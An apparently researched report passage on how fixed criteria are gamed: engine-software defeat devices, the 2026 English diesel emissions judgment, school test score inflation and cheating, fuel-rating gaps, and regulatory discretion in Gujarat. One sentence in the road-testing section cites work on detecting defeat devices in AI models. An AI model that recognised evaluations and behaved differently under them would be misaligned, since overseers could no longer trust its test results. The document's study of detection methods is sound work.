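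The switch could then alter fuel injection and how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating exhaust reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, but it had to last 120,000. Weakening the NOx controls on the road reduced wear on the filter.

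The stricter pass mark that Perez-Richet and Skreta propose would have done little to stop Volkswagen's defeat devices. It might have forced the company to make its cars run cleaner during tests, but the software could still have switched off that cleaner mode on the road.

Engine software constantly adjusts emission controls for legitimate reasons, so a change in emissions does not by itself reveal a defeat device. Contag and colleagues look for a monitor that works out whether conditions rule out a test and a modifier that changes the car's behaviour as a result. In Volkswagen's code, they traced the signal from the monitor to the modifier. The monitor is also hard to explain as engine control. An engine has to respond to heat and load, but combustion does not depend on whether the car has covered 5 km in ten minutes. An innocent explanation would also have to explain why the accepted distances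 followed official test cycles.

Fiat's device was less distinctive. The Fiat 500X has a catalyst that traps NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, after which the engine must run on a rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to purge it. Purging uses extra fuel and puts more soot into the filter. The software made purges less frequent from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. A timer alone is weaker evidence than a set of test-shaped curves, since there are ordinary reasons for an engine to behave differently once it has warmed up. But Bosch's documents showed two parallel sets of control logic, one labelled for the "homologation cycle" (the official approval test) and the other for "real driving".

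In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler said that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run emission controls only during one. The company had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published their study, whose main findings agreed with test results from the KBA, Germany's vehicle authority.

To search more widely, the researchers wrote a program that looks for Volkswagen's distance curves in engine software. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 software files, spanning eight years. Some of the files were bought or downloaded from car enthusiasts who modify engines. The researchers could not be certain that Bosch's leaked documents were authentic, but they checked that the documents matched the code at key points. I find the case against Volkswagen strong even without the documents, since the company publicly admitted using defeat devices.

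### A ban that needs judgment

The limit on NOx is a number, but the ban on defeat devices is not. US regulations define a defeat device as one that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. They make exceptions where:

- the official test substantially includes those conditions;
- the device is needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident;
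- it does no more than starting the engine requires;
- it applies only to emergency vehicles.

The European definition, in Regulation 715/2007, is very similar. Somebody has to decide what counts as normal use and how much danger to an engine justifies dirtier exhaust. A regulator could set a fixed temperature below which a maker may relax emission controls, but the maker could then design the car around that temperature.

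Manufacturers have relied heavily on the exceptions. After Volkswagen's exposure, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory. According to a University of Michigan account of the tests, the carmakers claimed that their devices were exempt rather than hiding them. Because such a claim can be true, it is harder to deal with than a hidden device.

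American and European rules differ more in procedure than in definition. The ICCT, a research organisation that studies transport emissions, compared the two and found the conditions for an exemption effectively identical (ICCT, 2016). In the United States, a manufacturer applying for approval must list every auxiliary device that affects emissions, state which conditions each one senses and justify its use. The rules on penalties for failing to disclose a device also differ.

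A disclosure rule gives the regulator a chance to judge an exception before millions of cars are on the road. It also makes concealment easier to punish, because the regulator only has to find a device missing from the manufacturer's list, rather than win what may be a long engineering argument about whether the device was justified. The rule cannot prevent outright lying, and Volkswagen lied to regulators in the United States, which had such a rule.

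### Twenty sample cars in London

A trial in London from October 2025 to March 2026 shows how much can depend on the interpretation of such a ban. About 1.6 million claims against 16 manufacturers led to the trial. The High Court tried the main legal questions using 20 sample vehicles from five of the manufacturers: Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. Lady Justice Cockerill gave judgment on 10 July 2026 and rejected most of the allegations.

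In the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory emission limits outside the laboratory test, so higher emissions on the road were not unlawful in themselves. According to the court's summary, a defeat device must sense some feature of the test or the test's boundary, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better when it does so. It was not enough for the claimants to show that the controls worked less well outside test conditions.

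*Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Constable, 2026), a later ruling by the judge managing the claims, notes that this interpretation excludes devices that merely optimise a car for the NEDC, a 20-minute laboratory drive. An English manufacturer may therefore tune a car to the test but may not make it recognise the test, although both kinds of car can pollute equally.

Two devices failed the court's test. One, used by Mercedes, affected the engine's coolant temperature. It operated only within certain ranges of air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure, and it had a timer. At the temperatures the emissions test allowed, the timer let the device run slightly longer than the test lasted. Cockerill inferred its purpose from how it worked, the KBA's findings, the limited documents and the lack of a credible explanation from Mercedes' expert. But Dawn's *Carmakers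 win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports that she did not find that it had reduced the effectiveness of the emission controls. Mercedes had removed it with a software update in December 2015.

Peugeot-Citroën's device split the main fuel injection in two. It operated only when seven conditions were met, and all seven coincided with the most demanding part of the test's motorway section. Cockerill accepted that its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, which are ordinary engineering aims. But because of a timer, it hardly ever operated in real driving, and in a road test it ran for only one second. She concluded that it gave the greatest benefit during the official test, and held that it was a device for recognising the test.

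An assessor who looked only at road emissions might have missed the Mercedes device, while one who accepted any genuine engineering purpose might have cleared the Peugeot-Citroën one. The court used discretion to catch both, which a numerical limit could not have done, but it needed a 369-page judgment to decide on cars built between 2012 and 2017.

The result depended heavily on how "defeat device" was defined. Cockerill also set out what she would have found if the definition had not required the purpose of recognising a test. The counts below cover four of the manufacturers.

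| Manufacturer | Alleged devices | Prohibited under the court's definition | Prohibited under the wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

According to the claimants, 12 of the 20 sample vehicles would have had prohibited devices under the wider definition, instead of three. The evidence was the same under both definitions. Most of the individual allegations would still have failed, either because the device operated only outside normal driving or because the claimants had not proved that it weakened the controls.

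The claimants had difficulty proving this, partly for technical reasons. The court held that an analysis on paper would usually be insufficient without test data, and that test data were also hard to interpret. None of the methods for isolating one device's effect on NOx fully satisfied the court.

The meaning of "normal" driving was also in dispute. The court limited it to temperatures between 3 and 30°C, altitudes up to 600 metres and no more than 95% of the vehicle's range of torque or engine speed. A device that weakened the controls only below 3°C would escape even the wider definition. The judge had to put numbers on a deliberately open phrase. As cases accumulate, judgment can produce new fixed criteria in this way, and a manufacturer that knows them can calibrate around them.

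The court was stricter about engine protection. It put the burden of proving an exception on the manufacturer and held that the risk of damage must be immediate and create a specific hazard during driving. It took into account the safety of other road users as well as damage to the engine. A manufacturer that only wanted to slow the wear on a part, as Volkswagen did with its filter, would presumably not qualify for the exception.

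The Court of Justice of the European Union has taken a stricter line on defeat devices in several rulings, but Cockerill chose not to follow them after Brexit. Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* warns that devices illegal across the European Union could therefore remain lawful in Great Britain. Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers planned to argue on appeal that Cockerill's definition was too narrow and conflicted with the EU Court's decisions.

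On 8 October the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Leigh Day, one of the firms acting for them, announced in *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) that they would ask the Court of Appeal directly. Constable had meanwhile kept an autumn trial on damages for Mercedes alone and postponed the claims against the other lead manufacturers. Mercedes has told the court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

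Criminal cases have also been slow. A German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in 2025, after a trial of almost four years, but they have appealed. Handelsblatt's *VW-Dieselaffäre* reports that a fifth fraud trial, of seven former executives and employees, has hearings scheduled until December 2028, more than thirteen years after the EPA's notice. A manager deciding whether to approve a defeat device could reasonably expect to have left the company long before any verdict.

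### Measuring cars on the road

One remedy is to measure emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The car's software then has no fixed speed curve to recognise, and traffic makes every trip a little different. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who studied Volkswagen's code, said in a UC San Diego news release that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore".

As with the coin toss in the previous section, the manufacturer can't tell in advance exactly which conditions will count. The only way to prepare for every likely trip is to build a car that is clean on most of them, which is the aim of the rule.

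The secrecy is incomplete, however, because fairness to manufacturers requires the rules of an official road test to specify which temperatures, altitudes and driving styles count. A car could then be built to run clean only within those limits. The High Court's definition already covers such "boundary devices", which detect the edge of the permitted test conditions. Wider limits reduce what a manufacturer gains from such a device, because they include more ordinary driving.

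Road results are also harder to compare. A hill, a headwind or an impatient driver can raise emissions without any defeat device, so a regulator needs to allow some tolerance before failing a car. A wider tolerance means fewer compliant cars fail because of test conditions, but it also lets more cars with excessive emissions pass.

Using both kinds of test and investigating the difference is the most informative approach. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* proposes driving slightly altered versions of the standard cycles and limiting how far emissions may depart from the official result, since a small change in speed should not triple the NOx. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in a car's emission controls without access to its software. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for AI models. These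 methods can show that a car behaves differently when conditions change, but deciding whether the difference is an excusable form of engine protection still takes judgment and usually the manufacturer's documents.

### What the case files leave out

A manufacturer has good commercial reasons to withhold those documents. In the London litigation, the carmakers argued that competitors could exploit the details of their emission controls, and the parties kept much of the material confidential. *English Court Gives Green Light For Public To Access Unredacted Pleadings* (Kent, 2025) reports that the court removed the restrictions on the written pleadings only in 2025, finding "no proper justification" for them. Judges also rely on experts to explain engine software, but *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group and Others* (Mosby, 2026) reports that Cockerill criticised three expert witnesses for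 not complying with their duties to the court.

None of these sources shows how common undetected gaming is. Contag and colleagues found 406 suspicious files among the 926 they searched (44%), but they collected many of the files from Volkswagen's own repair portal and were looking for a device that Volkswagen was already known to use. The same search would have missed Fiat's timer, which they found by examining that car separately. The 20 vehicles in London can't be used to estimate a rate either, because the court chose them to cover a broad range of technology.

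Road tests of many models are more representative, but the gap they reveal between laboratory and road results also includes the effects of lawful fitting to the test and ordinary differences in driving. Investigators cannot correct their figures by counting the devices they missed, because a car with a perfectly working defeat device gives the regulator the same passing result as a car without one.

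## Rewarded scores compared with measures that carry no reward

Researchers can estimate how much gaming occurs without observing it directly, by comparing the score that carries consequences with an unrewarded measure of the same thing. Suppose pupils gain eight months of progress on the maths test that decides their school's reputation, but only two months on another maths test. Some or all of the six-month difference probably reflects the particular test rather than real improvement in maths. Education researchers call this excess score inflation. Where no second measure exists, researchers can look for patterns that ordinary work would rarely produce, such as a cluster of results just above a pass mark or cleaner air on the days when a monitor runs.

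A gap between a rewarded measure and an unrewarded one can have causes other than gaming. The measures may cover different things or use different scales, and people may try harder on the one that is rewarded. Most of the work in a good study goes into ruling out these causes. Schools provide the richest evidence, since pupils take many tests of the same subject.

### A district that changed its test

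A large, poor urban school district in the United States gave its third-grade pupils a commercial multiple-choice test until the spring of 1986, then switched to a similar one. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) calls the old test C and the new one B to keep the district anonymous. The district published each school's results, and people there regarded the stakes as high. In 1990, after four years of Test B, the researchers gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

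The table gives the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of an American pupil seven months into third grade, which is about when the district tested. The last column rescores the 1990 Test C answers against a more recent national sample, close in date to Test B's, so it can be compared fairly with Test B.

| Subject | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 (old scale) | Test C, 1990 (newer scale) |
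|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | just over 3.1 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | about 3.4 |

The median school's maths score on the old test fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, although the district's published results barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.3. On comparable scales, the median school scored six months lower on Test C than on Test B. Among pupils who took both tests, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

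Pupils may have tried less on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another sample a parallel version of Test B a few weeks after the official one. The scores differed by no more than one month or two percentile points. Practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small loss of effort, but probably not one large enough to lower scores by six months.

What the pupils had learned carried over to the parallel version of Test B, which suggests that their teachers had not mainly drilled the exact questions on the official paper. It did not carry over to Test C, and only partly to a test that the researchers had written to match Test B in content but not in format, with some open-ended questions. On that test, pupils scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading, after an adjustment for its harder questions.

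The gap varied greatly between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower in maths on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Only five scored higher on Test C, by about three months at most.

The reading results are harder to interpret. The median school did equally well on both tests in 1990, but its score on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986, and its score on Test B had barely risen since the switch. Perhaps schools had inflated their reading scores on Test C while it counted and never learned to do the same on Test B, but a real decline in reading would produce the same figures. The maths comparison is stronger because it compares two tests from the same year.

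Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence for score inflation is thin, and that much of it comes from this one study, which identifies neither the district nor the tests. The objection has some merit, since nobody else can check the results against the district's records. But Koretz and colleagues had to promise anonymity to get any data. Many districts refused to take part, partly because of the political risk, and one withdrew weeks before the testing. If the districts with the most inflated scores were the most likely to refuse, the study would understate the problem.

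Later evidence is consistent with this. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) cites a study of Chicago in which younger pupils improved on the test that carried consequences but showed no similar gains on a state test that carried none. It also cites research by Fuller and colleagues that found a growing gap between results on the states' own tests and on a national test without stakes.

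### Teaching the subject and narrowing to the test

A teacher who knows that a test will cover fractions can respond by teaching them well. Another might drill only the kind of fraction question that appeared in past papers, and a third might change pupils' wrong answers after the test. All three would raise the rewarded score. On a different test of fractions, the well-taught pupils would keep their whole gain, the drilled pupils might keep part of it, and the pupils whose teacher cheated would show no gain.

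Suppose a syllabus contains 20 skills, but the test covers the same 10 every year. A class has mastered five of the tested skills and five of the others. Its teacher then spends more time on the tested skills, and the class ends up mastering nine of them but only three of the rest. The score rises from 50% to 90%, while mastery of the syllabus rises from 50% to 60%, so three-quarters of the rise in the score is inflation. If the test drew its 10 skills at random each year, the class would score about 60% on average, and the teacher would have little reason to neglect half the syllabus.

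Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, found that students did better on questions about skills that had made up a larger share of their state's test in earlier years. They take this as a sign that teachers aimed their lessons at those skills. However, test writers may return most often to the skills that matter most, in which case teachers would be right to spend more time on them. The pattern is therefore stronger evidence that teachers respond to predictable tests than that this response does harm.

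Whether test preparation does harm depends largely on the test. *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction* (Blazar and Pollard, 2017) describes critics' fear that teachers will neglect untested material and concentrate on "bubble" pupils, those close enough to the pass mark that extra help could get them over it. It also presents the opposing argument that preparation could improve teaching if the test is demanding and its tasks resemble what pupils will meet outside school. Similarly, the chemical plant's checklist bonus did harm only because of what the checklist left out.

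### Altered answers in Chicago

Cheating leaves different traces. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers or administrators in the Chicago public schools by combining two signs of it. They used every pupil's answer to every question on a standard multiple-choice test, and their main sample covers more than 35,000 classrooms between 1993 and 1999.

One sign is a large gain that disappears the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, and calculated

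*g*² + (1 − *n*)²,

where *g* is the class's rank this year and *n* is the rank of the same pupils' gain next year. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.10 scores 1.71 out of a possible 2. If a good teacher produced the gain, the pupils should keep most of it and might make ordinary progress the next year. Ranks of 0.95 and 0.50 give a score of only 1.15.

The other sign is an odd pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same answers to a block of questions for half the class. Jacob and Levitt measured how unlikely the most surprising block of identical answers was, how closely the class's answers agreed overall, and whether the agreement was concentrated in a few questions. They also checked whether pupils had got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

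Either sign of cheating can occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many more classes showed both than chance would explain. In a group of 1,000 classes, for example, the top 5% on each sign would be 50 classes. If the signs were unrelated, only two or three classes should be in the top 5% on both. If 13 or 14 are, about 11 have probably cheated, or 1.1% of the 1,000, which is close to their strictest estimate for a single subject test. They estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year cheated on at least one of four tests, depending on the cut-offs.

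In spring 2002 the school system let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows average gains since the previous year, in the test's own units.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
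| Suspicious answers, no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

On the retest, classes whose teachers had probably cheated lost more than half of their reading gain, while classes whose teachers appeared to be good kept all of theirs. Other classes had suspicious answers but no large gain, which is consistent with a teacher cheating to hide a bad year. The retest is unusually strong evidence because Jacob and Levitt identified the suspected classes beforehand.

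Their estimate is still a minimum. When they altered real answer sheets, changing six answers for half of a class, the method detected fewer than 60% of the cases. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it detected 4%. It also does not detect milder tricks, such as giving pupils extra time.

The study also tests Campbell's idea that corruption grows with the stakes. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also stopped promoting pupils in some grades who scored below a minimum. Cheating then increased in low-scoring classrooms. For a class one standard deviation below average, Jacob and Levitt attribute a rise in the cheating rate of 0.43 percentage points to probation and about 0.65 to the promotion rule, against a base rate of 1.1%. Classes well above average, which had little to fear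 from either policy, showed no significant change. No elementary school on probation had its staff replaced, the most severe penalty, during the period.

Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Those who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Mixed-grade classes, whose teachers had to handle two different papers, were 65% less likely to show signs of cheating. Jacob and Levitt think that ordinary safeguards, like those used by the companies that run university entrance tests, could cheaply remove most of this kind of cheating. These safeguards would not stop teachers from narrowing the syllabus.

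### Real learning under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act became law in January 2002 and spread a similar system across the United States. States had to test reading and maths every year in grades 3 to 8 and penalise certain schools that repeatedly made too little progress. Dee and Jacob examined whether children had learned more as a result, using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test on which schools had nothing to gain or lose.

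About half the states already had similar systems by 2002, so the law changed much less for them. Comparing them with the other states helps separate the law's effect from everything else that changed after 2002. Suppose two states were both on course for an average score of 235 in 2007. The one that had no such system before the law scored 245, and the one that already had a system scored 238. Whatever raised the second state's score by 3 points probably raised the first state's too, which leaves 7 points to attribute to the law.

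Dee and Jacob used the number of years each state had gone without its own system to estimate a gain of 7.2 points in fourth-grade maths by 2007. That is 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The version they published in 2011 gives the same effect size. The gains were smaller and less certain in eighth-grade maths, although low-achieving pupils seem to have benefited there. Dee and Jacob found no reliable improvement in fourth-grade reading.

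Some of the feared side effects also did not appear. Fourth-grade maths scores rose near the bottom and the top of the range, so schools had not helped only the "bubble" pupils, those near the pass mark. Dee and Jacob cite research on Chicago, though, in which those pupils gained while the weakest did not. Science, which the law left out of its sanctions, showed no significant change on the NAEP, and Dee and Jacob could rule out a loss larger than about 0.1 standard deviations. In the multitask model, this means that either the extra work on maths took little time from science, or it helped pupils with science enough to make up for the lost time.

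The design has a weakness because it relies on states with earlier systems to show what would have happened without the law. Dee and Jacob checked whether poverty, household income and other things that affect scores had changed differently in the two groups of states, and found no pattern that would explain the maths results. If the law also changed schools in the comparison states, the true effect would be larger than their estimate.

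These results are compatible with those of Koretz and colleagues. If a state's own test rose by 0.5 standard deviations while the NAEP rose by 0.23, more than half of the published gain would be inflation, but the children would still know more maths than before. Dee and Jacob estimated only the real part of such a gain, not how much the states' own tests exaggerated it.

The states also had some control over the criterion, because each set the score that counted as proficient on its own test. Dee and Jacob estimate that states new to accountability lowered this bar in fourth-grade maths by the equivalent of 8 to 10 NAEP points between 2003 and 2007, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. If it is right, schools in those states could have met their targets more easily without better teaching, and the lower bar would not have raised their NAEP scores.

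### Official fuel ratings and actual fuel use

In the car industry, the fuel that drivers buy is a measure that carries no reward. European carbon dioxide rules judge new cars by a laboratory rating, so drivers' fuel purchases do not affect whether a manufacturer complies. They can still be compared with the rating, because a car's carbon emissions depend closely on how much fuel it burns.

Data on 27 million visits to fuel stations show that, before the regulation, cars used about 5% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. By 2014 the difference was more than 40%. If a car rated at 6 litres per 100 km before the regulation were replaced by a successor rated at 4.2, the official improvement would be 1.8 litres, but consumption on the road would fall only from 6.3 litres to about 5.9. More than three-quarters of the official improvement would not occur on the road. In the actual market,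 gaming accounted for an estimated 75% of the apparent gain in fuel economy.

Drivers may have become more aggressive or traffic heavier, but that would explain the timing only if it happened when the rules arrived. The gap alone doesn't show how manufacturers produced it. Much of it may come from legally designing cars to do well on the test, without any software like Volkswagen's.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021) studied who gains from such gaming in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*. A buyer who believes a false rating may choose the wrong car, but gaming is also cheaper than real improvement, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. Their simulations suggest that buyers benefit overall under a wide range of assumptions, even when they believe the false rating. In a short account of the work, they estimate that under many of these assumptions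 the loss from bad choices is about a tenth of the price effect or less. For example, if gaming makes a car 400 euros cheaper, the buyer might lose around 40 euros by choosing badly.

The harm falls on people outside the sale. The extra emissions came to 30 million tons of carbon a year, which at 40 dollars a ton made the policy worth 1.2 billion dollars a year less than the official ratings implied. A regulator therefore cannot expect complaints from customers who have paid less for their cars, or restraint from competitors. Reynaert and Sallee found that a policy of this kind roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming while all the others are honest.

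### Days, loans and patients

When a monitor runs only on some days, pollution on those days can be compared with pollution on the others. Suppose an official air monitor samples every sixth day on a public schedule, while a satellite observes the haze daily. A factory that emits 100 units on ordinary days and 80 on sampled days will have an official average of 80 but a true average of about 97. A monitor that ran only on Sundays would find cleaner air because there is less traffic and work that day. A six-day schedule reaches each day of the week equally often, so the working week cannot explain a difference between sampled and unsampled days.

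The satellite data would still not show how the factory lowered its pollution on sampled days. If the managers postponed dirty work until the next day, the official record would improve but total pollution would stay the same. If they made a real cut on sampled days, total pollution would fall slightly. Researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether the air was unusually dirty just before or after a sampled day.

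Banks are a harder case, because the assessed party can also supply the measure. Regulators let some banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, and a lower estimate means that the bank needs less capital. Suppose a bank predicts that 1% of these loans will default, and 1.6% do. A recession could explain the error, but it explains much less if the bank also predicted 1% for similar loans whose capital requirement did not depend on its model, and 1.1% of those defaulted. Interest rates are another check, since a bank that charges more for a loan than its stated risk justifies may privately expect more defaults. Neither check is decisive, because the bank may have chosen which loans to put under its model.

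Hospitals may face targets for waiting times, the sort of target Bevan and Hood had in mind when they proposed assessing English hospitals less predictably. If emergency patients had to leave the department within four hours, a surge of departures in the last ten minutes would show that staff were working to the deadline, as intended. To find out whether patients suffered, a researcher would have to compare something the target doesn't cover, such as how many of those patients returned within a week. Even a higher return rate might mean only that the more difficult cases had taken longer.

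### Bunching at a cut-off

The surge of departures is an example of bunching, a cluster of results just on the favourable side of a cut-off. Researchers measure bunching by estimating how many results would have fallen at each point without the cut-off, usually from the smooth pattern farther from it.

Suppose a tax falls sharply once a car reaches 22 miles per gallon, and the wider pattern predicts 100 car models at each of the two steps below that mark and each of the two steps above it.

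| Position | Expected models | Observed models |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps below | 100 | 60 |
| One step below | 100 | 60 |
| One step above | 100 | 140 |
| Two steps above | 100 | 140 |

There are 80 fewer models below the mark than the 200 expected, and 80 more than expected above it. This suggests that manufacturers moved 40% of the models that would have fallen just short.

The figure depends on the prediction. If more efficient models were more common in this range anyway, the expected numbers might be 90 at each lower step and 110 at each higher one. Only 60 of 180 models, or 33%, would then have moved. A comparison with another country, or with the years before the tax, can help show whether the smooth pattern is right. Researchers must also choose how far from the mark to look, because a manufacturer might move a model by more than two steps.

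Bunching of this kind shows that manufacturers respond to the cut-off, but not how. One might have fitted better tyres or a lighter part, which saves some fuel in every car it sells, while another might have exploited a quirk of the laboratory test, with no effect on the road. Both models would cross the cut-off and look the same in the table.

A second measure could separate them in principle. But each step in this example might be 0.1 miles per gallon, or about 0.5% of a car's fuel consumption. Differences between drivers would easily hide a change that small, so researchers would need records from a great many cars of each model. They could instead ask each manufacturer what it had changed and judge the answer, as the court in London did with engine software.

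Bunching at a tax threshold can waste government revenue even without gaming, when a car's real fuel economy improves as much as its rating. A car driven 15,000 miles a year saves about three gallons annually when its fuel economy rises from 21.9 to 22 miles per gallon. If the tax drops by $1,000 at that point, the government gives up a lot of revenue to save very little fuel. A tax that fell gradually with every tenth of a mile per gallon would remove the reason to aim at one particular number, but it would still reward manufacturers for fitting their cars to the test.

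### The missing comparison with discretion

The evidence from schools and cars shows that a rewarded score can rise much faster than the quality behind it, and the Chicago evidence shows that cheating can increase with the stakes. None of this establishes that an assessor with discretion would have done better, because researchers in each case compared a fixed criterion that carried consequences with a weaker one or none, and no comparison group had an inspector in charge. Before 1996, Chicago used its test mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was progressing. Dee and Jacob compared states that already had systems like the new federal one with states that did not. The fuel data run from before the carbon rules to after them.

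Suppose a school is judged by a test, and its published score rises by eight months of learning while its pupils really gain two. The six-month gap measures how misleading the score is, but not whether the pupils would learn more if inspectors judged the school instead. Under inspection, the school's reputation might match its quality more closely, but its pupils might gain four months, or none, depending on what the inspectors noticed and whether the staff spent their time teaching or preparing for visits.

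Gaming of fixed criteria is also easier to detect. Jacob and Levitt could search for cheating because Chicago had kept every answer from every child. An inspector who was too lenient with a friendly head teacher might leave only a favourable report that looks the same as a deserved one. Researchers will therefore find more gaming where assessments leave more data, even if it is equally common elsewhere.

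A fair test would assign similar schools, factories or banks to either a fixed criterion or an assessor's judgment, with equal rewards at stake, and compare the two groups on a measure that neither system rewarded. That measure would have to stay unrewarded. Test C exposed the inflated scores on its successor only after Test C had stopped counting, and its own scores may well have been inflated in the same way when it still counted.

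## Studies that added or removed an assessor's discretion

An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides a partial test of this kind. Gujarat limits what a plant may emit, and the state's environmental regulator normally decides which plants to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator still chose where to make its ordinary visits but had to assign the extra ones at random. Because the emission limits did not change, the experiment concerns discretion over which plants to inspect, not over how much pollution to allow.

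### Inspectors who choose which plants to visit

In an early version of the study, Duflo and colleagues found that treated plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the limits. A government might judge its regulator by these measures. The extra visits also brought inspections up to a prescribed minimum frequency, which is a fixed criterion for the regulator. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, such as plants emitting five times the limit, and the treated plants complied only slightly more often.

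The experiment changed both the number of visits and how plants were chosen, so the weak result has two possible explanations. Inspections may achieve little however plants are chosen, or the random visits may have gone to the wrong plants. Duflo and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own. To separate the two, they built a model in which the regulator sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects a visit to cut pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's key quantities, then simulated assigning the same number of inspections entirely at random. In the model, the inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution about three times as much as the random ones.

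A small example shows how choosing which plants to visit could matter this much. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are very dirty and each would cut its pollution by 20 units after a visit, while the other 90 would change nothing. Twenty random visits would reach two of the dirty plants on average and cut pollution by 40 units. A regulator that knew enough to send six of its 20 visits to dirty plants would cut pollution by 120 units. With perfect information, it would reach all 10 and cut pollution by 200 units.

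The real regulator used its discretion heavily to target the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these plants may receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants receive fewer than one. The regulator had poor information about what the plants emitted, so better monitoring would have reduced pollution further. Poor information also gives plants a reason to hide their pollution, because a plant that looks clean can expect to go a year or more without a visit.

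The figure of three comes from a simulation that assumes the regulator chooses its targets to cut pollution. If inspectors had been sparing their friends, the model would be wrong about them. The raw results count against widespread favouritism, since inspectors who avoided the worst offenders would have found fewer of them than a random draw did. The study supports discretion over where to inspect, in one regulator with honest enough motives, but does not cover discretion over the verdict.

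### Auditors whom the plant used to choose

The same four economists had already run a two-year experiment on the private auditors who measured emissions at Gujarat's plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under this system routinely reported emissions just below the limit when the true emissions were typically higher. The reports bunched like the examples in the previous section, but the true readings show that this was mostly because auditors wrote down false numbers, not because plants adjusted their emissions to the limit.

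For some plants, the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditor and whether anybody checked the auditor's work. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants received a false report of compliance. The treated plants also reduced their emissions, which is the most important result because it shows that honest measurement changed the plants' behavior as well as their records.

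The experiment made all the changes together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Auditors may have become honest because a plant could no longer dismiss them, or because they expected someone to repeat their measurements. A government that wanted the cheapest reform might add spot checks and let firms keep choosing their auditors, but these results do not show whether that would work.

One experiment found that the regulator's discretion helped, and the other improved matters by taking away the plants' choice of auditor. The regulator wanted less pollution and used its discretion to find the dirtiest plants. Plants that wanted a clean report had used their choice to find an auditor who would give them one. In both experiments the emission limit was a fixed number, and its effect on pollution depended on who decided when and how to measure.

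### Precise and vague accounting standards

Accounting standards differ in how much they leave to judgment, so researchers can compare precise criteria with looser ones. Suppose a precise standard requires a company to record a leased machine as a debt if the lease payments are worth at least 90% of the machine's price. A company that wants to hide the debt can negotiate payments worth 89%, which leaves its risk almost unchanged, and an auditor who objects has no rule to cite. Accountants call this structuring a transaction, a form of fitting the product to the test.

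A vaguer standard might require the company to record the debt whenever it bears most of the risks of owning the machine. A lease worth 89% of the machine's value would then no longer automatically keep the debt off the company's books. But the company could argue that it bears less risk than it seems to, and the auditor would have no number to refute this with.

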